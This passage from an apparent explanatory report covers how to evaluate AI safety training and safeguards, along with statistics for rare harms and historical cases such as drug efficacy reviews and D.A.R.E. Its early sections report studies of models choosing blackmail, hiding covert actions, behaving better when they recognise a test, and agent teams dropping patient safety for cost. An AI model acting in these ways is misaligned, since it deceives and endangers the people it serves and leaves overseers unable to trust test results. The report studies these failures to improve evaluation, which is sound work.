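| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
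| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first result is surprisingly weak, given that all of the roughly 10,000 training examples showed an AI declining an opportunity very similar to those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues wanted examples with more reasoning, so they gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to consider its uncertainty and act openly. They deleted these instructions before training.

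In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only comments on it. In one example, someone who protects a power grid from hackers asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to do more without human approval. These conversations look very different from the test because the model never has to decide its own fate or use any tools. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test.

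The difference was bigger in the separate audits, for which Kutasov and colleagues used an automated assessment that covers a wider range of misconduct than the three scenarios. Training on test-like dilemmas lowered the score on the scenarios but did not reduce misconduct in the audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit result. The test-like training therefore behaved like a placebo outside the test. It could also do harm, because the developers would lose a test that had alerted them to a wider problem.

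Anthropic has seen a similar pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

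One of the experiments comes close to a sham control. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the model still made unethical choices in 19% of cases. Extra training on conversations about dilemmas therefore does little by itself, and the quality of the answers matters a lot. But rewriting may have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it, so the experiment does not prove that the reasons caused the improvement.

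Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, yet this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is further evidence that some training carries over to situations it doesn't cover, though 19% is still high.

Seven months later, another team at the same company was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many kinds of data that worked less well before finding data that worked beyond the test. They also say they have no systematic evidence on how well their methods will work on larger models. A developer who says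 only that a model has had ethical training therefore gives customers little reason to expect it to behave well on unfamiliar tasks.

### When a better score comes from recognising the test

An audit is also a test, so a good result in a new audit does not rule out evaluation awareness. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *m₁* of cases when it recognises a test and in a share *m₀* when it takes the situation for real use. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the evaluator will measure:

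misconduct rate = *a* × *m₁* + (1 − *a*) × *m₀*

Let *m₁* be 2% and *m₀* be 20%. If training raises *a* from 10% to 90%, the measured rate falls from 18.2% to 3.8%. The training appears to prevent almost four-fifths of the misconduct, but the model still misbehaves 20% of the time in situations it takes for real use.

OpenAI and Apollo Research faced this problem in 2025, when they trained models against covert behaviour, meaning actions that a model hides from the people it works for. The measured rate fell sharply, but the trained models' written reasoning also included more references to being in a test.

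The researchers edited the model's reasoning to add or remove recognition that it was being tested, then checked what it did next. Comparing cases where the model did and did not remark on the test would not have isolated the effect of recognition, because a model probably recognises crude scenarios more easily and may also be less tempted by them. Covert behaviour became rarer when recognition was added and more common when it was removed. Recognition therefore accounted for some of the good behaviour, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would survive in real use.

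Other researchers intervene in a model's internal activity instead. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which misbehaviour increased after researchers suppressed the activity linked to awareness of being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a check of this approach in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests. When they adjusted its internal activity, it behaved in a test as it did with real users. So the approach can expose a fault that researchers planted, but one that arises by accident may be harder to find.

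*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites more reassuring work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's statement that it is in a test has little effect on its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high rate of test awareness is therefore a reason to check whether it affects behaviour, but it does not prove that the safety training failed.

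Test awareness can also rise for reasons other than safety training. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the share of cases in which OpenAI's model o3 stated that it was in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during training meant to improve its abilities. If a developer had added safety training in the same period and compared the model before and after, the developer could easily have blamed the safety training for the rise.

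### What models recognise but do not say

Counting a model's remarks about being tested takes little effort, but it can miss most of the model's awareness of the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) covers six models whose internal activity anyone can inspect. The researchers derived a signal from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an evaluator. They then checked whether this signal could separate real conversations from questions in an honesty test.

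The signal at the best point in the network ranked a pair of prompts, one of each kind, in the right order more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test showed no sign of awareness. The correlation between the internal signal and what the model wrote never exceeded 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The internal signal is also an imperfect measure of test awareness. The honesty questions came from a different source than the real conversations, so the signal may partly reflect their topic or style. Still, Heidari and colleagues found that strengthening the test side of the signal made models talk about tests more often, which suggests that it is related to awareness. Very strong changes made one model return empty answers. An evaluator who suppresses awareness should therefore also try an equally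 strong random change, to check whether any new misconduct comes merely from damage to the model.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic used the tool when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was in a test but did not say so. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes tools of this kind more important.

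Evaluators without access to a model's internals can still ask it whether it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes unprompted awareness (how often a model mentions a test without being asked) from prompted awareness (how well it can tell tests from real use when asked). AISI measures prompted awareness on records of real work as well as on its tests. Without the real records, a high share of recognised tests would mean little, because the model might label everything a test.

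Some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable. AISI notes that many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to AI, so a well-informed model can reasonably treat such a task as a likely test. Heidari and colleagues mention a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model so often stated that it was being tested. This left the model's conduct untested, but knowing that is more useful than having an unreliable pass.

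### Well-behaved agents in badly behaved teams

Developers usually test one model in conversation with one user, but companies increasingly use teams of agents. Safety training may not carry over to a team, even if every agent behaves well alone.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They were told to make it catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. A second task, involving a news recommender, set up a similar conflict between avoiding misinformation and attracting views.

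The table shows how far the teams' safety scores fell below those of a single agent. The sepsis score is the share of cases the program caught, and the news score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
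| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on the news recommender task and the largest on the other task. A developer who had tested only the news recommender would have concluded that teams of this model were almost as safe as a single agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies, running each combination of model and remedy about 30 times. Neither of the two that many managers would try first, a group chat and having agents review each other's work, reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models.

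In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a document with safety requirements for the whole system and appointed one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anybody's work. Together, these measures brought the teams roughly level with single agents on sepsis and nearly level on news, except that Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind on news. Each measure alone helped only some models.

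In a related variant, the researchers told every programmer to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system, but the gap on the sepsis task remained. They attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix a danger they had noticed if it was outside their assigned part.

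In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. An AI system read the transcripts and judged whether agents had done these things. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but it could also see each run's final score, which may have biased its judgements and therefore the 84% figure. On the news task, the same explanation held consistently for only one of the five models.

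The scores also reflect how a program chooses to balance safety against cost, rather than its skill. A program that treated every patient would catch all the sepsis cases and have a perfect safety score, at $4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as the target because it shows how the trained model resolves the conflict when it does the whole task alone, though a hospital might prefer a different balance.

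The remedies also worked when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. For teams running on Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised ethics scores above those of a single agent, and adding a safety document raised them further. With the other models, the teams' scores were closer to a single agent's to begin with. All the models came from Anthropic, so companies that use another developer's models would need to repeat the test.

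### How to run the test

Before training starts, the evaluator should set aside whole kinds of situation, not just individual questions, and keep anything like them out of the training data. Suppose a test has 300 scenarios, made up of 100 variations on each of three dilemmas. If the correlation between a model's results on variations of the same dilemma is 0.5, then by the formula for teams of colleagues, the 300 scenarios are equivalent to only about six independent ones. At the same correlation, thirty dilemmas with ten variations each would be equivalent to about 55.

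In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. A second benchmark for the same failure is an easier test than an unfamiliar kind of work, so a developer should test with both.

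A quick way to check for narrow patterns is to change a detail that shouldn't matter. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. So its good behavior depended partly on the name, which matters to customers who rename the assistant.

People who did not prepare the training data should write the audit, because those who did may overlook the same situations in both. The auditors should not show the audit to the people who prepared the data. They should include ordinary tasks with no obvious moral dilemma, because a model that treats any scenario with an affair and a threatened shutdown as suspicious will pass many tests. Where privacy rules allow, the auditors can build test cases from records of real work.

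To measure what the safety content contributes, the developer needs a control model, which is a copy of the original model given the same amount of training in the same format, but on an irrelevant subject such as travel advice. Suppose misconduct falls from 20% to 8% in the safety-trained model and from 20% to 15% in the control. The safety content then accounts for 7 of the 12 points, and the other 5 come from extra training of any kind. Two training runs on the same data can turn out differently, so the developer should train several copies of each model if the budget allows.

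The evaluator should measure evaluation awareness in both models, using each model's remarks, its answers to direct questions and, where possible, its internal activity. If awareness rises equally in both, the safety content probably did not cause the rise. If it rises only in the safety-trained model, the evaluator should suppress that awareness and measure misconduct again in both models. If the safety-trained model's advantage then disappears, it came largely from recognising tests.

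Developers keep training models after safety training, so they also need to repeat the audit. Kutasov and colleagues followed four versions of a smaller Claude model through a later stage of training. The versions trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage. This is encouraging, but the later stage also aimed at harmlessness, so it was unlikely to undo the effects of the earlier training. Training on programming or business tasks would be a harder test, particularly if it rewards a model for finishing the job by any available means.

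*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a released model may show no trace of behaviour that evaluators could have detected midway through training. To catch such behaviour, a developer can save copies of the model at regular intervals during training and run part of the audit on each. The full audit should come at the end, on the model as customers will use it, with its tools, its instructions and, if they plan to run several agents together, the other agents.

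## Measuring rare harms after release

An audit before release can cover a few thousand situations, but a popular chatbot may have millions of conversations a day. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), harmful answers are often so rare that a model looks safe in testing, yet they would still occur at the scale of real use. Evaluators may therefore have to wait until after release to learn whether a safeguard prevents such harm, and even then there may be too few incidents to tell.

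### Why a clean record proves little

A company that adds a filter and has no incidents for three months may conclude that the filter works. If a harm occurs with probability *p* in each case and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for *p* is the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

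If no incident occurs in n independent conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication, for series of more than 30 patients. After 30,000 conversations without an incident, the true rate could still be one in 10,000, which would mean 100 incidents a day in a system handling a million conversations daily.

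The rule assumes that the company notices every incident. If it notices only one in ten, the limit rises to about 30/*n*, and the same clean record is compatible with one incident per 1,000 conversations.

A clean record is also weak evidence for the filter if incidents were unlikely without it. If the harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a company with no filter or a placebo filter has a 74% chance of getting through 30,000 conversations without an incident.

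Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how strongly a clean result, meaning one with no harmful responses, favours one harm rate over another twice as high. In a test with 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. By the same formula, an evaluator would need about 46,000 clean cases to favour a rate of one in 20,000 over one in 10,000 by ten to one.

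Developers can estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers without waiting for them to appear. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces such answers more often, to estimate how likely the original is to give them. It requires access to the model's internals and a second model to identify harmful answers, which sometimes misses them. The method doesn't measure how the answers affect people.

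### How many cases a comparison needs

The sample-size formula from the San Diego phishing trial also applies to rare harms. For a statistical power of 80%, 0.84 replaces 1.28. If the safeguard lowers the rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, each group needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.0001 × 0.9999 + 0.00005 × 0.99995] / (0.0001 − 0.00005)²

The first factor is 7.84, the bracketed term is about 0.00015, and the divisor is 0.0000000025, which gives about 470,000 cases in each group. The evaluator would expect about 47 incidents without the safeguard and 24 with it.

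For rare harms, the required number of incidents hardly depends on the rate. A trial of a safeguard that halves the harm always needs about 47 incidents in the group without it. If the safeguard prevents only one incident in ten, the number rises to about 1,500. The table gives the cases needed in each group:

| Harm rate without the safeguard | Safeguard halves the harm | Safeguard prevents one in ten |
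|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 15 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 47 million | 1.5 billion |

A trial can count only the incidents that the company detects, so its groups have to be twice as large if the company misses half of them. A large chatbot company could still run most of these trials, but a hospital with its own chatbot couldn't run any of them alone.

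### Leaving a small group without the safeguard

The most direct evidence comes from withholding the safeguard from a randomly chosen group, which can be much smaller than the group that gets it. If the smaller group contains 1% of users, it needs about 315,000 people instead of 470,000, because the company knows the harm rate among the other 99% almost exactly. The trial then involves about 31.5 million people in total.

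If the safeguard does halve the harm, about 16 of those 315,000 people will suffer a harm that it would have prevented. Medical researchers generally accept this kind of risk when experts don't know which treatment is better. In the CAST trial of heart drugs, patients who didn't get the active drugs were more likely to survive. A company that gives an untested safeguard to everyone is also experimenting on its users, but without a control group it may never learn whether the safeguard works.

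The medical argument is weaker for AI on consent. A patient in a trial agrees to take part, but someone who loses money to an AI-assisted scam may never have used the product, and the scammer's acceptance of the terms of service isn't the victim's consent. A company could also exaggerate its uncertainty to avoid paying for a safeguard that probably works.

Withholding a safeguard from a control group is easiest to justify when the safeguard is new, because the group keeps all the protection it already had. The possible harm should be limited and reparable, and the company should decide in advance how many extra incidents would end the trial. Once there is good evidence that the safeguard works, withholding it is no longer justified.

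### Staggered release and before-and-after comparisons

In a staggered release, everyone gets the safeguard, but at different times. A company might divide its business customers into eight groups and switch the safeguard on for one randomly chosen group each week. Companies often release features gradually to catch faults, so randomising the order adds little work. The main difficulty is keeping to that order, because important customers may ask to go first.

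The comparison ends when the last group gets the safeguard, which may be before enough incidents have occurred to measure its effect. It can also miss slow changes. If users start ignoring a warning after three months, or attackers need that long to find a way around a filter, an eight-week release will make the safeguard look better than it is.

If the company has already released the safeguard to everyone, it can compare the periods before and after. It should also follow a similar product that did not get the safeguard, so that it can subtract changes that affected both:

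effect = (after − before, with the safeguard) − (after − before, in the untouched product)

Suppose incidents per 100,000 sessions fall from 20 to 12 in the product with the safeguard and from 18 to 15 in the product without it. Subtracting the second drop from the first gives an estimated effect of five fewer incidents per 100,000 sessions. A before-and-after comparison of the protected product alone would give an estimate of eight.

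This calculation assumes that the two products would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The company can check whether they changed by similar amounts in the months before the release, but a new model in only one of them or a change in reporting could still spoil the comparison. If a safeguard reduces harm by 30% but comes with a button that doubles the share of incidents people report, the number of recorded incidents will rise by 40%.

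### Starting from the incidents

A case-control study needs far fewer records. The evaluator collects known incidents, picks comparable accounts where nothing went wrong, and checks how many in each group had the safeguard. The result is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (cases with it × controls without it) / (cases without it × controls with it)

In a hypothetical study, 60 of 200 users who lost money to a scam had a warning switched on, compared with 400 of 800 similar users who lost nothing. The odds ratio is (60 × 400) / (140 × 400), or 0.43. For a rare harm, this is close to the ratio of the two risks, so the risk of losing money was about 57% lower for users with the warning. The evaluator examined only 1,000 accounts, whereas a trial might need almost a million.

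However, users who switch on a warning may be more careful in other ways. The method also fails if everyone has the safeguard, and its results are distorted if the safeguard affects which incidents the company discovers.

Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, applied this approach, which doctors had used in the 1950s to link smoking with lung cancer, to flaws in software. Organisations often decide which flaws to repair first by a severity score called CVSS, and US government guidance recommended this. Allodi and Massacci asked whether attackers actually used the flaws with higher scores. They took their record of real attacks from the security company Symantec and compared flaws that could do similar kinds of damage. An early version of the study, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), gives these typical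 counts:

| Source of the flaws | Attackers used, medium or high score | Attackers used, low score |
|---|---|---|
| National database of known flaws | 48 of 960 (5%) | 4 of 289 (1.4%) |
| Flaws with a published demonstration of an attack | 104 of 878 (12%) | 3 of 235 (1.3%) |
| Flaws in attack kits on the black market | 76 of 93 (82%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

In the first row, attackers were more than three times as likely to use a flaw with a medium or high score as one with a low score. But an organisation that repaired all 960 medium- and high-scoring flaws would fix 48 of the 52 that attackers used, while one that repaired 960 of the 1,249 flaws at random would fix about 40. The score is therefore only slightly better than a sham score that picks flaws at random, and 19 in 20 of the repairs fix a flaw with no recorded attack. Allodi and Massacci concluded that repairing flaws solely because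 of a high score reduces risk negligibly. Checking what criminals sell is much more informative than the score.

Symantec's records mostly cover attacks on the general public, so the finding may not apply to a power station that spies have singled out. AI companies that use a risk score to choose accounts for review could make the same comparison by also reviewing an equal number of accounts picked at random.

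### Planting cases in live traffic

Evaluators can also run seeded tests in the live product, for example by posing as scammers who ask for help. These tests check the product's filters, monitoring systems and staff together, without waiting for rare incidents. If the company plants 300 cases and catches 90%, the 95% confidence interval is only about ±3.4 percentage points. Live tests can also show whether anyone reads the alerts outside office hours, which tests in a separate copy of the system can't.

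The planted cases have to be hard enough to be informative. Kaur considers an attack campaign that would succeed nine times in ten against an unsafe system and once in ten against a safe one. One failed campaign of this kind provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts that each had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the problem. If the campaign is equally likely to succeed against both systems, its failure provides no evidence.

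A seeded test can also help estimate how many real cases the company has missed. If monitoring catches 40% of the planted cases and has found 200 real ones, there were probably about 500 real cases, of which it missed about 300. This assumes real cases are as easy to catch as planted ones, but they may be harder because criminals try to hide. The test measures detection, not harm. A trusted person needs a list of the planted cases so that staff don't report one to the police.

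### A login check with two very different results

Computer security has had decades to collect evidence from live systems, but much of it is still hard to interpret. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies that linked security measures to incidents in real organisations. Eleven came from industry and seven from universities, and none was a randomised trial. The measures most consistently linked to fewer incidents were installing security updates quickly and reducing the number of ways into a system, for example by closing unused connections.

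The most puzzling results concerned multi-factor authentication, an extra login check that usually asks for a code from the user's phone. It seemed to prevent 99% of break-ins to individual accounts, but a study of insurance claims by organisations found that it had the smallest benefit of eleven measures.

The 99% comes from Microsoft. Meyer, Burt and colleagues, in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts from April to September 2022. They could not rely on reports, because people who discover a break-in often just change their password. Instead, specialists examined a sample of suspicious accounts by hand. The researchers then estimated what share of all break-ins these reviews had covered and scaled up the confirmed cases:

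| | With the extra check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed break-ins | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share of all break-ins covered | 2.2% to 3.0% | 0.18% to 0.26% |
| Estimated break-ins in total | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Estimated share of accounts broken into | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The reduction is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.2%. Much of the gap comes from the estimate that reviewers saw a far smaller share of break-ins to unprotected accounts. But if they had seen the same share in both groups, the reduction would still be about 91%.

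Accounts with the extra check may also have had more careful administrators. Meyer and colleagues partly avoided this problem by examining 7,861 protected accounts where attackers already had the password and tried to use it. The check stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Microsoft sells the product it was evaluating, but there is very good evidence that the check protects individual accounts.

In the insurance study, *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of US claims and reported incidents. For each security measure, it divided the probability of an incident among organisations without the measure by the probability among those with it. The ratio was 5.58 for automatically enforcing secure settings on computers, but only 1.44 for using the extra login check throughout the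 organisation. A ratio of 1.44 means that organisations with the measure were about 31% less likely to have an incident.

The login check's position at the bottom of the list is misleading, because the other ten measures had the highest ratios in the questionnaire. Marsh McLennan added the login check to explain why such a popular measure was missing from the top ten. The gap between 31% and 99% still needs an explanation, and several are possible.

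**Uneven implementation.** One unprotected account may be enough for an attacker. At Microsoft's estimated rates, and assuming break-ins are independent, a company with 1,000 accounts and no extra checks is almost certain to have at least one break-in over the five months. Protecting 900 of the accounts lowers the chance only to about 66%, while protecting all 1,000 lowers it to about 8%. In the insurance data, organisations that required the check for remote logins had slightly fewer incidents (a ratio of 1.25), while those that required it for administrators had slightly more (a ratio of 0.85). In a later study, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), organisations whose checks resisted phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than those with other kinds of check.

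Woods and Seymour suggest that the broker's clients may be large organisations whose attackers are skilled enough to get around the login check. Insurance claims also include attacks that don't involve a login. If a third of claims began with a stolen password, even a perfect login check could prevent at most a third of them.

Confounding can distort these comparisons because organisations with and without the check differ in other ways that affect their risk. Banks, for example, invest heavily in security but suffer many attacks because they are attractive targets. In one of the reviewed studies, 69% of organisations with the extra check paid the ransom after a ransomware attack, compared with 81% of those without it. The check does not help restore locked files, so the organisations using it were probably better prepared in general. Confounding may also exaggerate the benefit of secure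 settings, because 96% of organisations said they had them. The 5.58 figure therefore comes from comparing almost all the organisations with a few that probably neglected much else.

AI evaluators can model a simple check on the ransom result. If users with a safeguard also suffer less of a harm that the safeguard cannot affect, they probably differ from users without it in other ways. For example, people who switch on a warning about medical doses might also fall for fewer scams. The evaluator should then be reluctant to credit the warning for their lower rate of dosing errors.

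Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a measure seems to matter more than whether it has the measure. They therefore doubt that laws requiring specific measures would reduce risk much. Similarly, a regulator that asks only whether an AI company has a human approval step or a content filter could miss how well the company implements it.

### When harm moves elsewhere

Someone who is blocked by a safeguard may cause the same harm through another account, another company's product or an openly available model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. This is called displacement. The net benefit of a safeguard is:

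harm prevented = harm blocked × (1 − share that happens elsewhere instead)

If a filter blocks 100 scams and the scammers carry out 80 of them with another tool, the filter has prevented 20, though the company's own records will show 100 blocked.

Displacement can distort comparisons between regions as well as between accounts. Suppose two regions each have 100 successful scams a month, and a company introduces a filter in one of them. The filter stops 50 scams there, but 40 of the scammers open accounts in the other region and succeed. The protected region now has 50 scams and the unprotected one has 140, so the filter seems to prevent 64% of scams, but the total has fallen by only 5%, from 200 to 190.

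A test at one company can also understate what a safeguard would achieve if every company had it, because scammers would then have fewer unprotected models to switch to. This matters to a regulator considering a requirement for the whole industry, but the requirement would achieve less if scammers could switch to an openly available model.

A company can detect some displacement by linking accounts that share a payment card or device. To detect the rest, it needs to measure harm where the victims are, for instance by comparing fraud reports to banks across regions that get the filter at different times. Even substantial displacement doesn't make a filter a placebo, because the alternative may be less capable or harder to use and some people will give up. But if someone releases a good enough alternative, the filter's net benefit can disappear even though its miss rate stays the same.

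### Data on AI incidents

Most of these methods need a count of incidents and a count of the cases in which one could have occurred. For AI, the public rarely has both. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI-generated content for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that there is only limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are.

AI companies publish analyses of misuse they have discovered, including cyberattacks by criminals and government-linked groups. These analyses show what attackers do, but not how many cases the companies missed. Companies also have usage records that outsiders can't see, such as the session totals missing from Anthropic's comparison of approval modes.

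Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports. They are useful for discovering new kinds of harm and finding cases to investigate, but much less useful for measuring trends, because entries could double due to more harm, more users or more interest from journalists. Private harms, such as a wrong dose taken at home, may never appear.

To evaluate safeguards, researchers would need several more facts about each incident:

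- the product, the model version and the date
- which safeguards were on, and whether any of them raised an alarm
- how serious the harm was and who discovered it
- whether the same person had tried elsewhere, if anyone knows
- how many comparable sessions took place with and without the safeguard in the same period

Security researchers have made progress with limited data. Woods and Seymour describe how an academic built a database of ransomware victims from press reports, which led to several further studies. Many other studies used data that companies disclosed under breach notification laws. Two insurers, each less than eight years old, produced useful evidence from their own claims, so a new industry doesn't need decades of records to begin measuring harms.

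Publishing detailed incident reports can identify victims or show criminals which attacks work. Woods and Seymour therefore suggest that public agencies collect reports of cyber incidents and remove sensitive details before publishing them. An agency that did this for AI could give approved researchers the full records and publish only totals for each type of safeguard.

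## What made earlier fields withdraw useless measures

People often keep a measure long after the evidence has turned against it. NIST advised against forced password changes seven years after the first study of them, and prohibited them eight years later. Medicine, schools and airports were also slow to change, and in each case the change took more than a new study.

### The American drug review

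Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States after showing that it was safe, without having to show that it worked. Senator Estes Kefauver held widely reported hearings on drug prices and the poor evidence for many products, but Congress acted only after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. The scandal over thalidomide's safety led both houses to vote unanimously for a reform that required companies to show that new drugs worked.

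The new law required proof of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, even for drugs already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* describes how the agency re-reviewed everything it had approved since 1938. In June 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of six experts. Over three years they judged about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses, or between three and four uses per panel per week. They rated only 12% of the drugs as effective for every use their makers claimed.

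The other 88% of the drugs were not all useless, since a drug with good evidence for four of its five uses would fall outside the 12%. The panels also ran no trials of their own and relied on what the companies submitted, so a drug could get a poor rating because nobody had studied it properly. Many of the drugs that failed were therefore untested, and only some were placebos in the sense used here.

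Acting on the ratings took much longer than producing them. By 1984 the FDA had classed 2,225 of 3,443 products as effective and 1,051 (31%) as not effective, and 167 cases were still open. Some companies had gone to court, including Upjohn, which fought to keep selling Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics. Public health groups sued over the delays, and in 1972 a federal court ordered the agency to move faster.

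In 1973 the Supreme Court removed one of the biggest obstacles by ruling that a company without adequate studies had no automatic right to a hearing before the FDA withdrew its drug. The agency only had to point out that the maker had no good evidence, not prove that the drug was useless. Herley complains that nobody can ever prove a security measure unnecessary. Drug law avoided this problem by putting the burden of proof on the seller.

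### Medical practices that failed a later test

The 1962 law did not cover surgery or most of the ways doctors use a drug once it is on the market. In these areas, correction depends on researchers deciding to test what their colleagues already do. The CAST trial of heart drugs is a famous example.

Vinay Prasad and colleagues counted such cases in *A decade of reversal* (2013). They went through ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, from 2001 to 2010, and found 1,344 articles that examined a medical practice. According to Advisory Board (2013), a healthcare research firm, only 27% of these tested an existing practice, while the rest tested something new. HospiMedica gives the results for the 363 articles on existing practices:

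| Result | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal: the practice was no better than a lesser one | 146 | 40% |
| Reaffirmation: the practice was better than a lesser one | 138 | 38% |
| Inconclusive | 79 | 22% |

Advisory Board concluded from this that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective, which doesn't follow. Researchers are more likely to test a practice if they already doubt it, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a later survey of cancer journals, counts 64 reversals (13%) among 495 randomised trials of established practices between 2009 and 2018, which shows how much the choice of journals and methods can matter. The share of useless practices in medicine as a whole could be higher or lower than either figure. The same caution will apply to AI if evaluators start with the safeguards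 that look most doubtful.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 reversals. But a single trial can be wrong. In the cancer survey, 24 of the apparent reversals had a later systematic review with a clear verdict, and four of those were contradicted, so a field that dropped every practice after one bad result would sometimes drop a good one.

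These surveys count failed tests, which don't oblige anyone to stop using a practice. A surgeon can keep performing an operation that failed its test as long as patients want it and insurers pay for it. The 27% also suggests an incentive problem, since a company can make a lot of money by showing that its new drug works, but hardly anyone profits from showing that an old practice doesn't.

### D.A.R.E.

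In 1983 the Los Angeles police and schools started Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., in which police officers visited classrooms to teach children how to refuse drugs. Most American school districts eventually adopted it. Federal law reserved some grant money for lessons taught by uniformed officers.

*How Effective Is Drug Abuse Resistance Education?* (Ennett et al., 1994) combined eight of the better evaluations. Children who took the course scored an average of 0.42 standard deviations higher on knowledge about drugs. The effect on drug use was 0.06 standard deviations, which would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. An evaluator who had tested only knowledge, which is easier to measure than drug use, would have called the course a success.

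Five years later, *Project DARE: No Effects at 10-Year Follow-Up* (Lynam et al., 1999) reported on 1,002 young people who had been in the sixth grade when the study began. The comparison group had received their schools' usual drug education, so the study shows that D.A.R.E. was no better than the usual course, but can't show that it was no better than nothing. A district deciding which course to buy would mainly want the comparison with the usual course.

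D.A.R.E. remained popular with parents and police officers throughout. A head teacher could see that the lessons took place and that the children enjoyed them, but nobody could see the drug use that the lessons failed to prevent.

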